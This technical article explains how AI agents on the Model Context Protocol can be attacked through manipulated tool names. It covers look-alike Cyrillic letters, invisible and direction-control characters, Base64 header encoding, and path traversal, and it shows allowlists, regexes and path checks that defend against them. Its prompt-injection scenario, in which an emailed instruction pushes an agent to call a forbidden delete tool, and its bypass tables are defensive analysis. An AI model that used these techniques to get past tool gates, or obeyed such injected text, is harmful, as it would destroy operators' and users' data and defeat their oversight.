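# Tool-name injection attacks on AI agents: look-alike characters, hidden characters, path traversal and the checks that stop them

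## How a tool name gets from the model to a running tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text, so to read a file or search a mailbox, it writes the name of a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software then looks up the name and runs the matching code. Careful operators have the software first check the name against a list of permitted or forbidden tools. A tool-name injection attack alters the name to try to defeat that check or fool a person watching the agent. For example, an attacker might replace a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one that looks the same, or write the name so that later software treats it as a file path.

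Attackers used these tricks long before AI agents existed, for example by putting look-alike characters in web addresses and extra path segments in file requests. The difference with agents is that a model writes the tool name, and strangers can often write part of what the model reads.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A host, the application that runs the model, connects to one or more servers, which are programs that offer tools. The MCP documentation gives Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples of hosts. When the project released its revision of 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories,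 all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The July revision was apparently still current in November, when *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) set out how the maintainers would plan the next one.

A small invented setup will serve as the running example. A server offers `read_file`, `list_labels` and `delete_file`. The operator of the host wants the agent to use only `read_file` and `list_labels`, and has put those two names on an allowlist, a closed list outside which the software refuses everything. The attacker wants `delete_file` to run. Real deployments look much like this. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a host that connects to Google's Gmail server with an allowlist of reading and drafting tools, `list_labels` among them, and refuses a request for something like `delete_everything`. (Metere works for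 Enclawed, the company that ships this host, and the paper is a preprint.)

### One call, step by step

The host begins by asking the server what it offers, with a request named `tools/list`. Cut down to the fields that matter, the result looks like this:

```json
{
  "tools": [
    { "name": "read_file",
      "title": "Read a file",
      "description": "Return the contents of a file",
      "inputSchema": { "type": "object" } },
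    { "name": "list_labels",
      "description": "List the labels in a mailbox",
      "inputSchema": { "type": "object" } },
    { "name": "delete_file",
      "description": "Delete a file",
      "inputSchema": { "type": "object" } }
  ]
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's specification, *Tools* (2026), defines `name` as the tool's unique identifier and `title` as an optional, friendlier label for display. The server's operator writes these fields and may change the set of tools later. The host copies the names and descriptions into the text the model works from. According to Metere, the typical host passes on everything the server lists, so connecting to a server amounts to accepting every tool on it, including any the operator adds later.

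The model picks a tool and writes its name and arguments in a structured form. The host wraps these in a `tools/call` message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "notes.txt" }
  }
}
```

The gate should check the message before it is sent. The gate is the component that decides from the tool name whether a call may go ahead, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not supply one. MCP recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call, and it requires servers to implement access controls. An early description of the architecture, Model Context Protocol (2024), makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. But no step in the protocol compares the tool name with an operator's list, so the builder has to add that comparison in the host, a network gateway, or the server.

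Metere puts the check in the host. Each server has a registry entry with its own closed list of permitted tools, and the host consults that list on every call, not just when it first connects. If the tool's name is missing from the list, the host refuses the call before sending anything, even if the server advertised the tool. A server with no registry entry cannot receive calls. A check like this stops a plain request for `delete_file` in the running example.

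A name that the gate admits passes to the dispatcher, which finds and runs the matching tool. In MCP this usually takes two lookups. The host finds which server the name belongs to and sends the message there, and the server then finds the function registered under that name. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so a host with several servers needs a way to distinguish two tools that are both named `search`. If the server finds no function under the name, it returns an error with the code -32602 and a message such as "Unknown tool: invalid_tool_name". Otherwise, it runs the function and returns the result, which the host gives to the model as further text.

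There is a complication when the host reaches the server over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Since the July 2026 revision the name travels twice, once in a header at the top of the request and once in the body. Without the other headers and fields, the request looks like this:

```http
Mcp-Name: read_file

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "read_file", "arguments": { "path": "notes.txt" } } }
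```

The header lets gateways and load balancers sort traffic without unpacking the body. However, a gateway could approve a call because the header names `read_file`, while the server runs `delete_file` from the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires a server that processes the body to reject any request in which the two copies of the name differ, with a `HeaderMismatch` error. Servers on older revisions don't make this comparison, so a gateway that enforces policy based on the headers should reject requests whose headers give no protocol version, or one that is too old.

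The Model Context Protocol project's documents differ slightly on how far to rely on the header. The release announcement recommends it as a basis for gateways to authorise calls directly, but the proposal that introduced the headers warns that neither servers nor intermediaries may treat header values as trusted input for security decisions. That warning seems to be mainly about the headers that copy a tool's arguments, though the proposal also mentions a malicious client that evades a policy by misstating the operation it performs. A gateway can safely refuse a call based on the header, but its approvals are reliable only if the server behind it compares the header with the body.

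### What a name is made of

A computer represents a tool name as a sequence of numbers. Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a, for example, is U+0061, with the digits in hexadecimal. To store or send text, software converts the code points into bytes, usually with UTF-8. This encoding uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, digit and common punctuation mark, and two to four bytes for everything else. The shape on the screen, called a glyph, is separate from both the code point and the bytes, and comes from the font.

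Nothing obliges two different code points to have different glyphs. The Cyrillic letter а, U+0430, looks the same as the Latin a in most fonts. Here are two names with their UTF-8 bytes, the second name containing the Cyrillic letter:

```
read_file    72 65 61    64 5F 66 69 6C 65
reаd_file    72 65 D0 B0 64 5F 66 69 6C 65
```

Both names have nine characters and look identical to a person, but they differ at the third character, so a program that compares them finds them unequal. A tool registered under one name has no connection with a tool registered under the other.

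Two strings can also look and mean the same to a reader but contain different code points. Unicode can represent é as the single code point U+00E9 or as a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. The Unicode standard treats the two versions as equivalent, but the ordinary equality test in most programming languages does not, unless the programmer first converts both to a common form. This conversion is one kind of normalisation, and it can strengthen or weaken a security check.

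Conversely, the same name can be written with different bytes, which causes trouble for gates that look at raw traffic. JSON, the format of the messages above, lets a writer replace any character with an escape code, so `"re\u0061d_file"` in a message body becomes exactly `read_file` once parsed. The HTTP header uses a different encoding. HTTP header values must be plain ASCII, the basic Latin character set, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only recommends that tool names keep to such characters. MCP therefore has clients convert any other name to UTF-8 and then to Base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes with ordinary letters and digits.

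Suppose, then, that a gateway forbids `delete_file` by searching the raw header for that string. A hostile client could encode a name that has no need of encoding and send

```http
Mcp-Name: =?base64?ZGVsZXRlX2ZpbGU=?=
```

which decodes to `delete_file`. The gateway's search finds nothing. The server decodes the header, as the rules require, sees that it equals the name in the body, and runs the tool. The specification already contains the repair: an intermediary that inspects these values must decode them first. A gateway that compared the raw header with a list of permitted names would also be in breach of that rule, but it would err by refusing the call.

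### Who can influence the name

The attacker with the least access is someone who can only get text to the model. An agent reads web pages, emails, documents and the output of its tools, and any of these may contain instructions. Planting such text so that the model acts on it is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorisation, because someone who sends the agent an email can use the agent's permissions without having them. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program tricked into misusing its own authority. Surapani and colleagues add that a tool such as an inbox can be both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

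In the running example, the attacker sends an email that tells the agent to delete `notes.txt`. If the model obeys and writes `delete_file`, the gate refuses. The attacker can then send more emails, each trying to get the model to write a different variant of the name, but has no access to the names on the server, the allowlist or the dispatcher's code. The attack therefore needs a string that the gate admits and the dispatcher still resolves to `delete_file`. Metere assumes that such attempts will happen and counts the model among the untrusted components, which is why ordinary software enforces the list.

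Someone who runs a tool server has more control, because they choose the names, titles and descriptions that the model and the user see, and also write the code behind them. A dishonest operator whose `read_file` is already on the allowlist doesn't need text tricks, because the code under that name can do anything the server can do. Checking names gives no protection here, and Metere says his mechanism does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. Name tricks become useful to an operator whose tools nobody would knowingly choose. Such an operator can register a name that looks like a trusted one, or the same name as a tool on another server, hoping the host will send calls to the wrong server. Metere calls the second practice tool-name shadowing and reports that adversarial testing has found it in unprotected setups with several servers.

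The third attacker can alter messages in transit. Encryption between host and server keeps out strangers on the network, but a company's own proxies and gateways often decrypt the traffic to inspect it, and anyone who controls one of those can rewrite a tool name after the host's gate has approved it. The rule that the names in the header and body must match catches a change to only one of them. If the attacker changes both to `delete_file`, the server receives an ordinary request with matching names, which a second allowlist check at the server would catch. A local server that exchanges messages with the host through a pipe on the same machine has no network path to attack, though other software on that machine may still be able to interfere.

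### Four readers of one string

Up to four people or components handle a tool's name before the tool runs. A person who approves the call sees glyphs, and may not see the name at all if the host displays the `title` instead. The model works on tokens, the chunks into which its software cuts text. A name with a Cyrillic letter produces different tokens from the Latin version, but the model may still treat the two as the same word. The gate compares code points or bytes. The dispatcher looks up the string, perhaps after trimming spaces or converting capitals to lowercase, or perhaps by treating it as part of a file path.

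A manipulated tool name matters only if two of these readers interpret it differently. If all four interpret `delete_file` as the same tool, there is no deception, and the policy determines what happens next. Even when interpretations differ, an attacker who can only inject text gains nothing by getting past the gate unless the dispatcher then resolves the string to a tool that the operator did not authorise. Four calls in the running example illustrate this. Two of them are checked against a denylist, which blocks the names on it and allows all others.

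| Name in the call | Gate | Dispatcher | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Allowlist: admits | Looks up the exact string | `read_file` |
| `reаd_file` with a Cyrillic а | Allowlist: refuses | Never receives the name | Nothing |
| `delete_file` with a space at the end | Denylist of `delete_file`: admits | Looks up the exact string and finds no tool | Nothing; "Unknown tool" error |
| `delete_file` with a space at the end | Denylist of `delete_file`: admits | Removes the space, then looks up the name | `delete_file` |

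In both denylist cases, the gate fails because the extra space makes the string differ from the forbidden entry, but the file is deleted only when the dispatcher is tolerant. Someone assessing a report that a strange name "bypassed the filter" therefore has to check what the dispatcher did with the name. An error from the server still suggests a weak gate, which may become dangerous if a programmer later makes the lookup more tolerant.

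A disagreement over a tool name that involves the person or the model can cause harm even when the gate and the dispatcher both work correctly. Suppose the server's operator also lists a tool named `reаd_file`, with a Cyrillic `а`, whose code deletes files. An administrator setting up the allowlist mistakes it for the ordinary `read_file` and copies the name from the screen. When the model later calls that tool, the gate finds an exact match, the dispatcher runs the tool with that name, and the files are deleted.

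## Look-alike, invisible and direction-changing characters

A single Cyrillic letter misled the administrator who copied `reаd_file` into the allowlist. Invisible characters and characters that change the order in which text appears can also make a name misleading. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) tried all three kinds as ways around the safety training of language models. Unicode includes them for ordinary writing, so finding one in a document does not prove an attack. Finding one in a tool name is more suspicious, because MCP recommends that names use only ASCII characters.

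### Homoglyphs

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points, such as the Latin e and the Cyrillic е (U+0435, bytes D0 B5). The forbidden tool in the running example, `delete_file`, has four e's, and replacing one or more of them with the Cyrillic е gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 look-alike spellings. The Cyrillic і can also replace the Latin i, which raises the number to 31. A denylist that compares whole names would need an entry for each.

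Unicode encodes the Latin a and the Cyrillic а as separate characters, even though they look the same. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (2010) explains why. Older encodings often kept such letters separate, and merging them would have made it impossible to convert text from those encodings to Unicode and back without loss. Letters that look alike can also have different lower-case forms. For example, the Russian capital В becomes в, while the Latin B becomes b. ASCII has a few look-alikes too, since many fonts draw the lower-case l and the digit 1 almost identically.

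Russian and Bulgarian are written in Cyrillic letters, and people also mix alphabets for good reasons, as in the Russian "XML-документы" ("XML documents"). A check for mixed alphabets is still reasonable for tool names. It would catch `dеlete_file`, because Cyrillic has no convincing substitute for the f and the fake must keep the Latin letter. It would miss a fake `copy` spelled entirely in Cyrillic, `сору`. The Unicode Consortium calls such pairs whole-script confusables and gives "scope" as an example.

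Requiring ASCII catches both fakes. But it lets through `Iist_labels`, which begins with a capital I, and any name that uses "rn" to imitate an m. A program that compares code points can tell these from the real names, but a person reading a small font may not.

The Unicode Consortium also cautioned that people often overstate the role of look-alike characters in spoofing. Most phishing addresses, it wrote, were more like "secure-wellsfargo.com", which uses plain letters and merely sounds official. It was writing about web addresses in 2010, but a dishonest tool server can similarly offer a tool named `read_file_secure`, which would pass any check on characters.

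### Zero-width and tag characters

Some characters have no glyph of their own. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the standard, describes layout controls as characters that stay invisible but influence line breaks, the choice of glyphs and the direction of text. Three of them matter most here:

- U+200B, the zero-width space, marks a place where a line may break. It is useful in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which do not put spaces between words.
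- U+200C, the zero-width non-joiner, keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise join.
- U+200D, the zero-width joiner, asks for a join. Emoji also use it to combine several pictures into one.

Many languages need the joiner and the non-joiner for correct spelling, so Unicode has allowed them in identifiers since version 5.1, though only in certain scripts and positions. Even there, they may have no visible effect. According to the Unicode Consortium, the non-joiner changes the appearance of Malayalam text in only about half the cases when it is placed between linked pairs of consonants.

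Between Latin letters there is usually nothing to see at all. One exception is the "fi" in `delete_file`: a font that normally fuses the two letters will draw them separately if U+200C stands between them. The bytes always show the difference. Here the altered name has a zero-width space before the underscore:

```
delete_file           64 65 6C 65 74 65           5F 66 69 6C 65
delete[U+200B]_file   64 65 6C 65 74 65 E2 80 8B  5F 66 69 6C 65
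```

An attacker can insert as many zero-width characters as a name has room for, whereas a homoglyph has to replace an existing character, which limits the number of variants. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested invisible characters on twelve commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They inserted the characters into the negative words of hateful tweets, either one in the middle of the word or one between every two letters. Eleven of the twelve services were vulnerable, eight of them strongly. In a separate demonstration, Google Translate rendered a doctored "I wanna kill you" into Italian as "ti voglio bene" ("I love you").

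Pajola and Conti attribute the failures to the step that converts words into numbers. A word with hidden characters inside is missing from the software's vocabulary, so the software drops it or marks it as unknown. The services have probably changed since 2021, but a denylist of tool names still fails for much the same reason, since it recognises only the spellings that someone put in it. (Anyone looking up the characters should know that the paper calls U+200C the joiner, when it is the non-joiner.)

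Tag characters, U+E0000 to U+E007F, are also invisible. Most of them correspond to ASCII characters, with hexadecimal E0000 added to the code point, so the tag version of the letter a (U+0061) is U+E0061. The Unicode Consortium explains in the same chapter that they were meant for marking up text from within where no markup language was available, and that it now deprecates their use for labelling languages. They are now used mainly in the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales. They are better known as a way to smuggle instructions to a model, because they can spell out whole invisible sentences, but a gate checking a tool name treats each one as just another code point.

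A character that takes four bytes in UTF-8 has a length of one in Python but two in JavaScript, which measures strings in 16-bit units. The same name can therefore pass a length limit in one part of a system and fail it in another.

### Direction controls

Computers store text in the order in which people read it, called logical order. Most scripts run from left to right on the screen, but Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, except for their numbers. A Hebrew sentence that contains a price or an English name therefore changes direction midway. The Unicode Consortium (2025) sets out the rules for displaying such text in its bidirectional algorithm, UAX #9. Each character has a built-in direction, which software uses to arrange the text on the screen. Where the result would be wrong, a writer can add invisible direction controls.

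The right-to-left override, U+202E, is the bluntest of them. It forces every character after it to run from right to left, until a closing character (U+202C) or the end of the paragraph. The Unicode Consortium gives part numbers that mix English letters, digits and Hebrew letters as a legitimate use, and advises writers to avoid overrides wherever possible because of the security risk. A hostile server could use one as follows:

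```
stored:   [U+202E] e l i f _ d a e r
shown:    read_file
```

Isolates are gentler. The characters U+2066 to U+2068 each open a stretch of text with its own direction, and U+2069 closes it. Unicode added them in version 6.3, because the older controls disturbed the surrounding text too much. A right-to-left isolate does not reverse the letters of a Latin word, which keep their own direction, but it can change the order of blocks. Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, point out that nesting isolates allows almost any rearrangement of a string. In the next example RLI opens a right-to-left isolate, LRI a left-to-right one, and PDI closes either:

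```
stored:   [RLI] [LRI] file [PDI] _ [LRI] delete [PDI] [PDI]
shown:    delete_file
```

The override changes only how the name appears on screen. A gate that compares the name's code points with the allowlist entry `read_file` finds U+202E where the r should be and refuses the call, as it would if the extra character were a comma.

An exact-match gate should compare strings code point by code point. The Unicode Consortium says that direction controls should have no effect on the comparison of text, which is sensible advice for sorting a list or searching a document. Functions written for those purposes often follow it, and may treat `read_file` with a hidden direction override as equal to `read_file` without one.

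People who read approval screens and logs have no such protection. If a server registers the reversed name above, the host may ask the user, "Allow read_file?" If the user agrees and the host has no allowlist, the hostile tool runs. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on coding agents, similarly warns that an operator who approves a "sudo" prompt, which grants administrator rights, may be approving a command other than the one on the screen. The warning is based on Boucher and Anderson's work with compilers rather than on a test of approval screens, and how far it holds depends on how each host displays its prompt.

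In a log, an override that nothing closes also reverses the rest of the line. If the model asks for U+202E followed by `delete_file`, and the gate refuses, the entry might look like this:

```
stored:   tool=[U+202E]delete_file result=refused
shown:    tool=desufer=tluser elif_eteled
```

Searching the log for `delete_file` still finds this entry because the stored order has not changed. The same search would miss the name stored backwards, even though it looks right on screen.

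Printing every invisible character as a visible code, such as `\u202E`, is safer than wrapping each name in isolates before displaying it. Isolates stop the text inside them from affecting the text outside, but a name may contain U+2069, which would close the wrapper early.

That also deals with the backspace, U+0008, which *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) includes among the characters that make code look different from what it is. On many terminals, `delete_file` followed by eleven backspaces and `list_labels` appears as `list_labels`, because the two names have the same length.

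### One name, five checks

The table below shows how `delete_file` and seven disguised versions fare against checks that an operator might use. The denylist contains only `delete_file` and compares whole names. The substring search refuses any name that contains `delete_file`. The regular expression `delete.*file` is unanchored, so it can match anywhere in the name, and it refuses any name in which "delete" comes before "file". The allowlist contains `read_file` and `list_labels`. The person is told to refuse `delete_file` and sees only the displayed form.

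| Stored string | Displayed as | Code points / UTF-8 bytes | Denylist | Substring search | Unanchored pattern | Exact-match allowlist | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delete_file` | `delete_file` | 11 / 11 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `d` U+0435 `lete_file` | `dеlete_file` | 11 / 12 | Admits | Admits | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| `delete` U+200B `_file` | `delete_file` | 12 / 14 | Admits | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
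| `delete_file` with U+200B between every two characters | `delete_file` | 21 / 41 | Admits | Admits | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| `delete_file` U+E0061 | `delete_file` | 12 / 15 | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| U+202E `elif_eteled` | `delete_file` | 12 / 14 | Admits | Admits | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |
| U+202E `delete_file` | `elif_eteled` | 12 / 14 | Admits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | May approve |
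| `file_delete` with six isolate controls | `delete_file` | 17 / 29 | Admits | Admits | Admits | Refuses | Refuses |

The allowlist refuses every row because none of the strings equals `read_file` or `list_labels`. Its author did not need to know that tag characters exist. The denylist stops only the plain name. The substring search also catches disguised names that keep the eleven characters together. The looser pattern catches one more case, but one invisible character inside "delete" would defeat it.

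Regular expressions are riskier still when an operator uses them to admit names. An operator who wants only lower-case letters and underscores might write `[a-z_]+`. Without anchors, that pattern matches every row of the table, because one ordinary letter anywhere satisfies it. The anchored version, `^[a-z_]+$`, rejects all the disguised names, but it also admits the plain `delete_file`, so it can support a list of permitted tools but not replace one. The shorthand `\w` is a poor substitute for `[a-z_]` because in Python it includes Cyrillic letters, so `^\w+$` admits the homoglyph version.

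The person does surprisingly well, because most of the disguised names still look like `delete_file`, which the person is watching for. People tend to miss a dangerous tool whose name looks like a permitted one, as with `reаd_file` or the reversed `elif_daer`. A denylist tends to miss a forbidden name that has changed in memory but looks the same on the screen.

### When a disguised name reaches a tool

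The disguise that gets a name past a denylist usually also stops the dispatcher from finding a tool, so an "Admits" in the table does not by itself mean that the attack succeeds. The call does harm only if someone has registered a tool under the disguised string, or if a later step turns the string back into `delete_file`.

Boucher and Anderson demonstrated look-alike registration with functions in source code. They defined two functions that both appeared to be named `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н. A program that seemed to call the Latin version ran the Cyrillic one. The attack worked in ten of the twelve programming languages they tried. They suggest that an attacker could put such a function in a shared library, such as a fake `hashPassword` that leaks the password and then returns the correct hash. The same experiment with invisible characters mostly failed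 because nearly all the compilers rejected function names that contained them.

MCP recommends ASCII names but does not require them, so a server can register either kind of disguised name unless the host refuses it. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol, includes name collisions and tool-name squatting, in which someone claims a name that users associate with another tool. Shen and colleagues kept a threat only if they found evidence that somebody had carried it out, in a laboratory or in practice. For squatting, they cite community reports from two public server registries, Smithery and Glama. Those reports concern poisoned tool descriptions, so they provide little evidence of how often anyone uses look-alike characters in a name.

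A server's operator gains little by using a look-alike name to get past a denylist. Instead of registering a tool as `dеlete_file`, the operator could register the same code as `tidy_up`, which would also pass the denylist. Look-alike names are more useful for deceiving the person who fills in an allowlist or the model that chooses between tools.

An attacker who can only send email can use a disguised name without a dishonest server if the dispatcher cleans up names before looking them up, as in the earlier example with the trailing space. A function that deletes invisible characters would turn four of the table's disguised names back into `delete_file`: both versions with U+200B, the one with a tag character, and the one with an override in front of the plain name. The other three would still differ from `delete_file`. Removing the override from the reversed name leaves `elif_eteled`, removing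 the isolates leaves `file_delete`, and the Cyrillic letter stays because it isn't invisible. NFKC, the Unicode normalisation that turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, doesn't change the Cyrillic letter either.

Boucher and Anderson found a real case of this in Microsoft's programming language C#. To their surprise, it accepted direction controls anywhere inside a variable name and treated the result as the same variable. A reviewer who searched the source for a forbidden name could miss it, while the compiler would still recognise it. This behaviour applies to names in program code, so a tool server written in C# does not have this problem if it stores tool names as ordinary strings and compares them exactly.

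Whatever the cleaning step does, it should run before the gate or not at all, and the dispatcher should receive the exact string that the gate approved.

### From false web addresses to Trojan Source

Fraudsters used look-alike names well before most software could handle Unicode. In July 2000, one registered paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, and emailed PayPal's customers about a large payment supposedly waiting for them. Fraudsters had more opportunities to imitate names from 2003, when domain names could begin to include letters from other alphabets. Davis (2004) wrote the first draft of a Unicode report on security, dated 12 October 2004. Cover Pages (2005) reported on the document in July 2005 and identified visual spoofing as the reason for it.

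The 2010 edition of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* (UTR #36) explains why Unicode keeps the alphabets separate, but the report is a poor guide to current practice. The Consortium says in a notice on the report that nobody has maintained it since 2014 and that some of its advice may mislead. Developers will find better guidance in the newer standards that partly replace it, including UTS #39 on security mechanisms and UTS #55 on source code.

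Attackers have used a direction control, the right-to-left override (U+202E), to disguise programs as documents in email attachments. A file whose name is `invoice` followed by U+202E and then `fdp.exe` appears as `invoiceexe.pdf`, but Windows runs it as a program. Boucher and Anderson note that at least one family of malware hid the names of its system services in a similar way.

Their own contribution was to apply the idea to program code. They announced it on 1 November 2021, on the blog of the Cambridge security group, and presented the full paper at a USENIX conference in 2023. Most programming languages ignore whatever is in a comment, including direction controls. An attacker can therefore arrange a comment so that part of it seems to lie outside:

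```
stored:   /* if (isAdmin) { begin admins only */
shown:    /* begin admins only */ if (isAdmin) {
```

A reviewer sees a test for administrators, but the compiler follows the stored order, in which that test is part of a comment, so the code meant for administrators runs for everyone. Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The compilers worked correctly, but the reviewers who were supposed to catch malicious changes saw a different program from the one the compilers processed. A host that relies on a person to approve tool calls has a similar weakness.

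Boucher and Anderson gave the companies and projects involved 99 days to prepare. *Trojan Source* (2021), the announcement on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, gives two numbers from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2021-42574 for the attack with direction controls and CVE-2021-42694 for the variant with homoglyphs. The catalogue's operator issued both against the Unicode specification. The Unicode Consortium replied in 2022 that its documents had described direction controls since the first version of the standard in 1991, and that misleading text is a known consequence of human writing systems. That reply is fair, but before the disclosure Boucher and Anderson had found only one compiler, for the language Solidity, with any defence against direction controls, and isolates got past it.

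Of the nineteen organisations that the pair first contacted, nine committed to a repair. They disagreed about where it belonged:

| Software | Change after the disclosure |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Shows a warning and makes direction controls visible |
| Bitbucket | Makes direction controls visible |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Show both direction controls and possible homoglyphs |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses of direction controls |
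| Rust compiler | Rejects unescaped direction controls; it already warned about confusable letters |
| GCC compiler | Warns about misused direction controls by default |
| LLVM | Added checks to a separate analysis tool, citing the compiler's speed |
| Java | None; its team considered the problem one for editors |

*Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the Trojan Source project's web page, recommends that compilers warn about or reject unclosed direction controls and names with confusable letters from mixed alphabets, and that editors make these characters visible. Similarly, an agent's host can refuse to register a tool whose name contains such characters, and its approval screen can show them as codes.

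A scan of GitHub gives some idea of how often such characters turn up by accident. At the request of Boucher and Anderson, GitHub searched more than a billion commits from 2021 for unclosed direction controls in comments and strings, and found them in 7,444. The authors judged 98.8% of these to be false alarms. Some came from genuine right-to-left text, and others from invisible characters at the start of file paths, which they suspect developers' tools had inserted. (The rest included deliberate uses, such as JavaScript that someone had obscured on purpose.)

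These characters also survive copy and paste, so an administrator can accidentally put one in an allowlist. The entry then looks right, but the gate rejects the genuine tool on every call. This is a nuisance, not a security hole, and printing the entry's code points shows the cause.

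## Names that are read as paths, addresses or commands

The name `../admin/wipe` contains only lower-case letters, dots and slashes, with no hidden or look-alike characters, so a host that refuses only non-ASCII characters would let it through. But in a file system `..` means "go up one folder", so the name can lead to a program that the operator never offered as a tool. Web servers and command shells give special meanings to other common characters, such as the question mark and the semicolon.

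These tricks work only if some component joins the name to a file path, a web address or a command line. A dispatcher that looks up names in an in-memory table finds no entry for `../admin/wipe` and returns an "Unknown tool" error.

### Tools, plugins and skills stored under their own names

When a name is read as a file path, security engineers call the problem path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. According to *CWE-22* from GCVE, a public vulnerability database, a program has this weakness when it uses outside input to build a path that should stay inside a certain folder, but doesn't neutralise the parts that could lead outside it. GCVE links 15,939 vulnerabilities to the entry.

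Agent software turns names into paths for several reasons. A small tool server may keep one script per tool in a folder and run the script whose name matches the call. A host may also store tool descriptions as files. Katz explains in *Dynamic context discovery* that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, does this so that the model can look up a tool when needed instead of carrying every description in its context. The change cut token use by 46.9% in runs that called an MCP tool. Cursor makes one folder per server. A bug report on its forum, *MCP tool descriptor files (tools/\*.json) not written on initial server connection*, gives the location as `~/.cursor/projects/<workspace-slug>/mcps/<server-id>/tools/`, with 64 files for a server with 64 tools.

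Neither Katz nor the bug report explains how Cursor chooses the file names, and neither mentions a vulnerability. But if a host used each tool's name as the file name, a hostile server could place a file outside the folder by listing a tool with `../` in its name. A check on tool calls would come too late, because the host would write the files soon after connecting, before the model had called anything.

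None of the advisories found from 2025 and 2026 describes this happening with a tool's name. The closest cases involve plugins and skills, which are packages that extend an agent. OSV's *GHSA-qrq5-wjgg-rvqw* (2026) covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, which named each plugin's folder after the plugin. It first removed the scope, the part of a package name that identifies the publisher:

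```
name in the package:   @malicious/..
without the scope:     ..
install folder:        ~/.openclaw/extensions/..  =  ~/.openclaw
```

The plugin's files could therefore end up among OpenClaw's own. A search for `../` in the original name would have found nothing, because the slash comes before the dots. On Windows, OpenClaw also failed to handle backslashes, which allowed deeper traversal. The flaw is rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, but the attack works only if an operator installs the malicious plugin. According to OSV, the installation may happen on a separate machine, which would reduce the danger to the machine that runs the agent.

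OpenClaw had a similar flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off area where an agent can work. When it copied a skill there, it used the skill's `name` field as part of the destination. A name that contained `../` or was itself a full path could send the files outside the sandbox, according to GCVE's *GHSA-XW4P-PW82-HQR7* (2026). The flaw affected only people who had turned the sandbox on. In a third case, from GitLab's advisory database, skillctl, a program for managing skills, accepted `.` and `..` as names for a fork, so a rename could have overwritten the parent folder.

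### Checking where a path leads

Suppose that the server in the running example keeps one program per tool in `/srv/tools`, and the dispatcher adds the requested name to that folder:

```
base folder:   /srv/tools
name:          ../admin/wipe
joined:        /srv/tools/../admin/wipe
resolved:      /srv/admin/wipe
```

The `..` cancels `tools`, so the path resolves to `/srv/admin/wipe`. The dispatcher runs that program if the server's account has permission to.

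A programmer might try to prevent this by testing whether the path begins with `/srv/tools`. The table compares two versions of that test with the correct check, which resolves the path and then compares whole components (the parts between the slashes).

| Name | Resolved path | Joined path begins with `/srv/tools` | Resolved path begins with `/srv/tools` | Resolved path has the components `srv`, `tools` |
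|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `/srv/tools/read_file` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `../admin/wipe` | `/srv/admin/wipe` | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| `../tools-old/wipe` | `/srv/tools-old/wipe` | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| `./delete_file` | `/srv/tools/delete_file` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The first test is worthless here, because every joined path starts with the base folder. The second fails on `/srv/tools-old`, whose first ten characters are `/srv/tools`. Programmers have made this mistake in MCP software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes it in the Filesystem server, one of the MCP project's own reference implementations. The security company Cymulate gives the example of a server restricted to `/private/tmp/allowed_dir` that also opened `/private/tmp/allowed_dir_sensitive_credentials`. Versions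 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 contain the repair. (In this case the path came from an argument, but a path built from a tool name needs the same check.)

In Python, the correct check looks like this:

```python
base = Path("/srv/tools").resolve()
target = (base / name).resolve()
if target == base or not target.is_relative_to(base):
    refuse()
```

`resolve` works out every `..` and follows links, and `is_relative_to` compares paths component by component. The equality test handles names such as `.`, which lead to the folder itself. The code also handles names that are already full paths. When Python or Rust joins `/srv/tools` to `/srv/admin/wipe`, the second path replaces the first, which can surprise programmers. The same skillctl advisory describes such a case, in which a configuration file could set a skill's destination to `/home/user/.ssh` and a later step then deleted that folder's contents.

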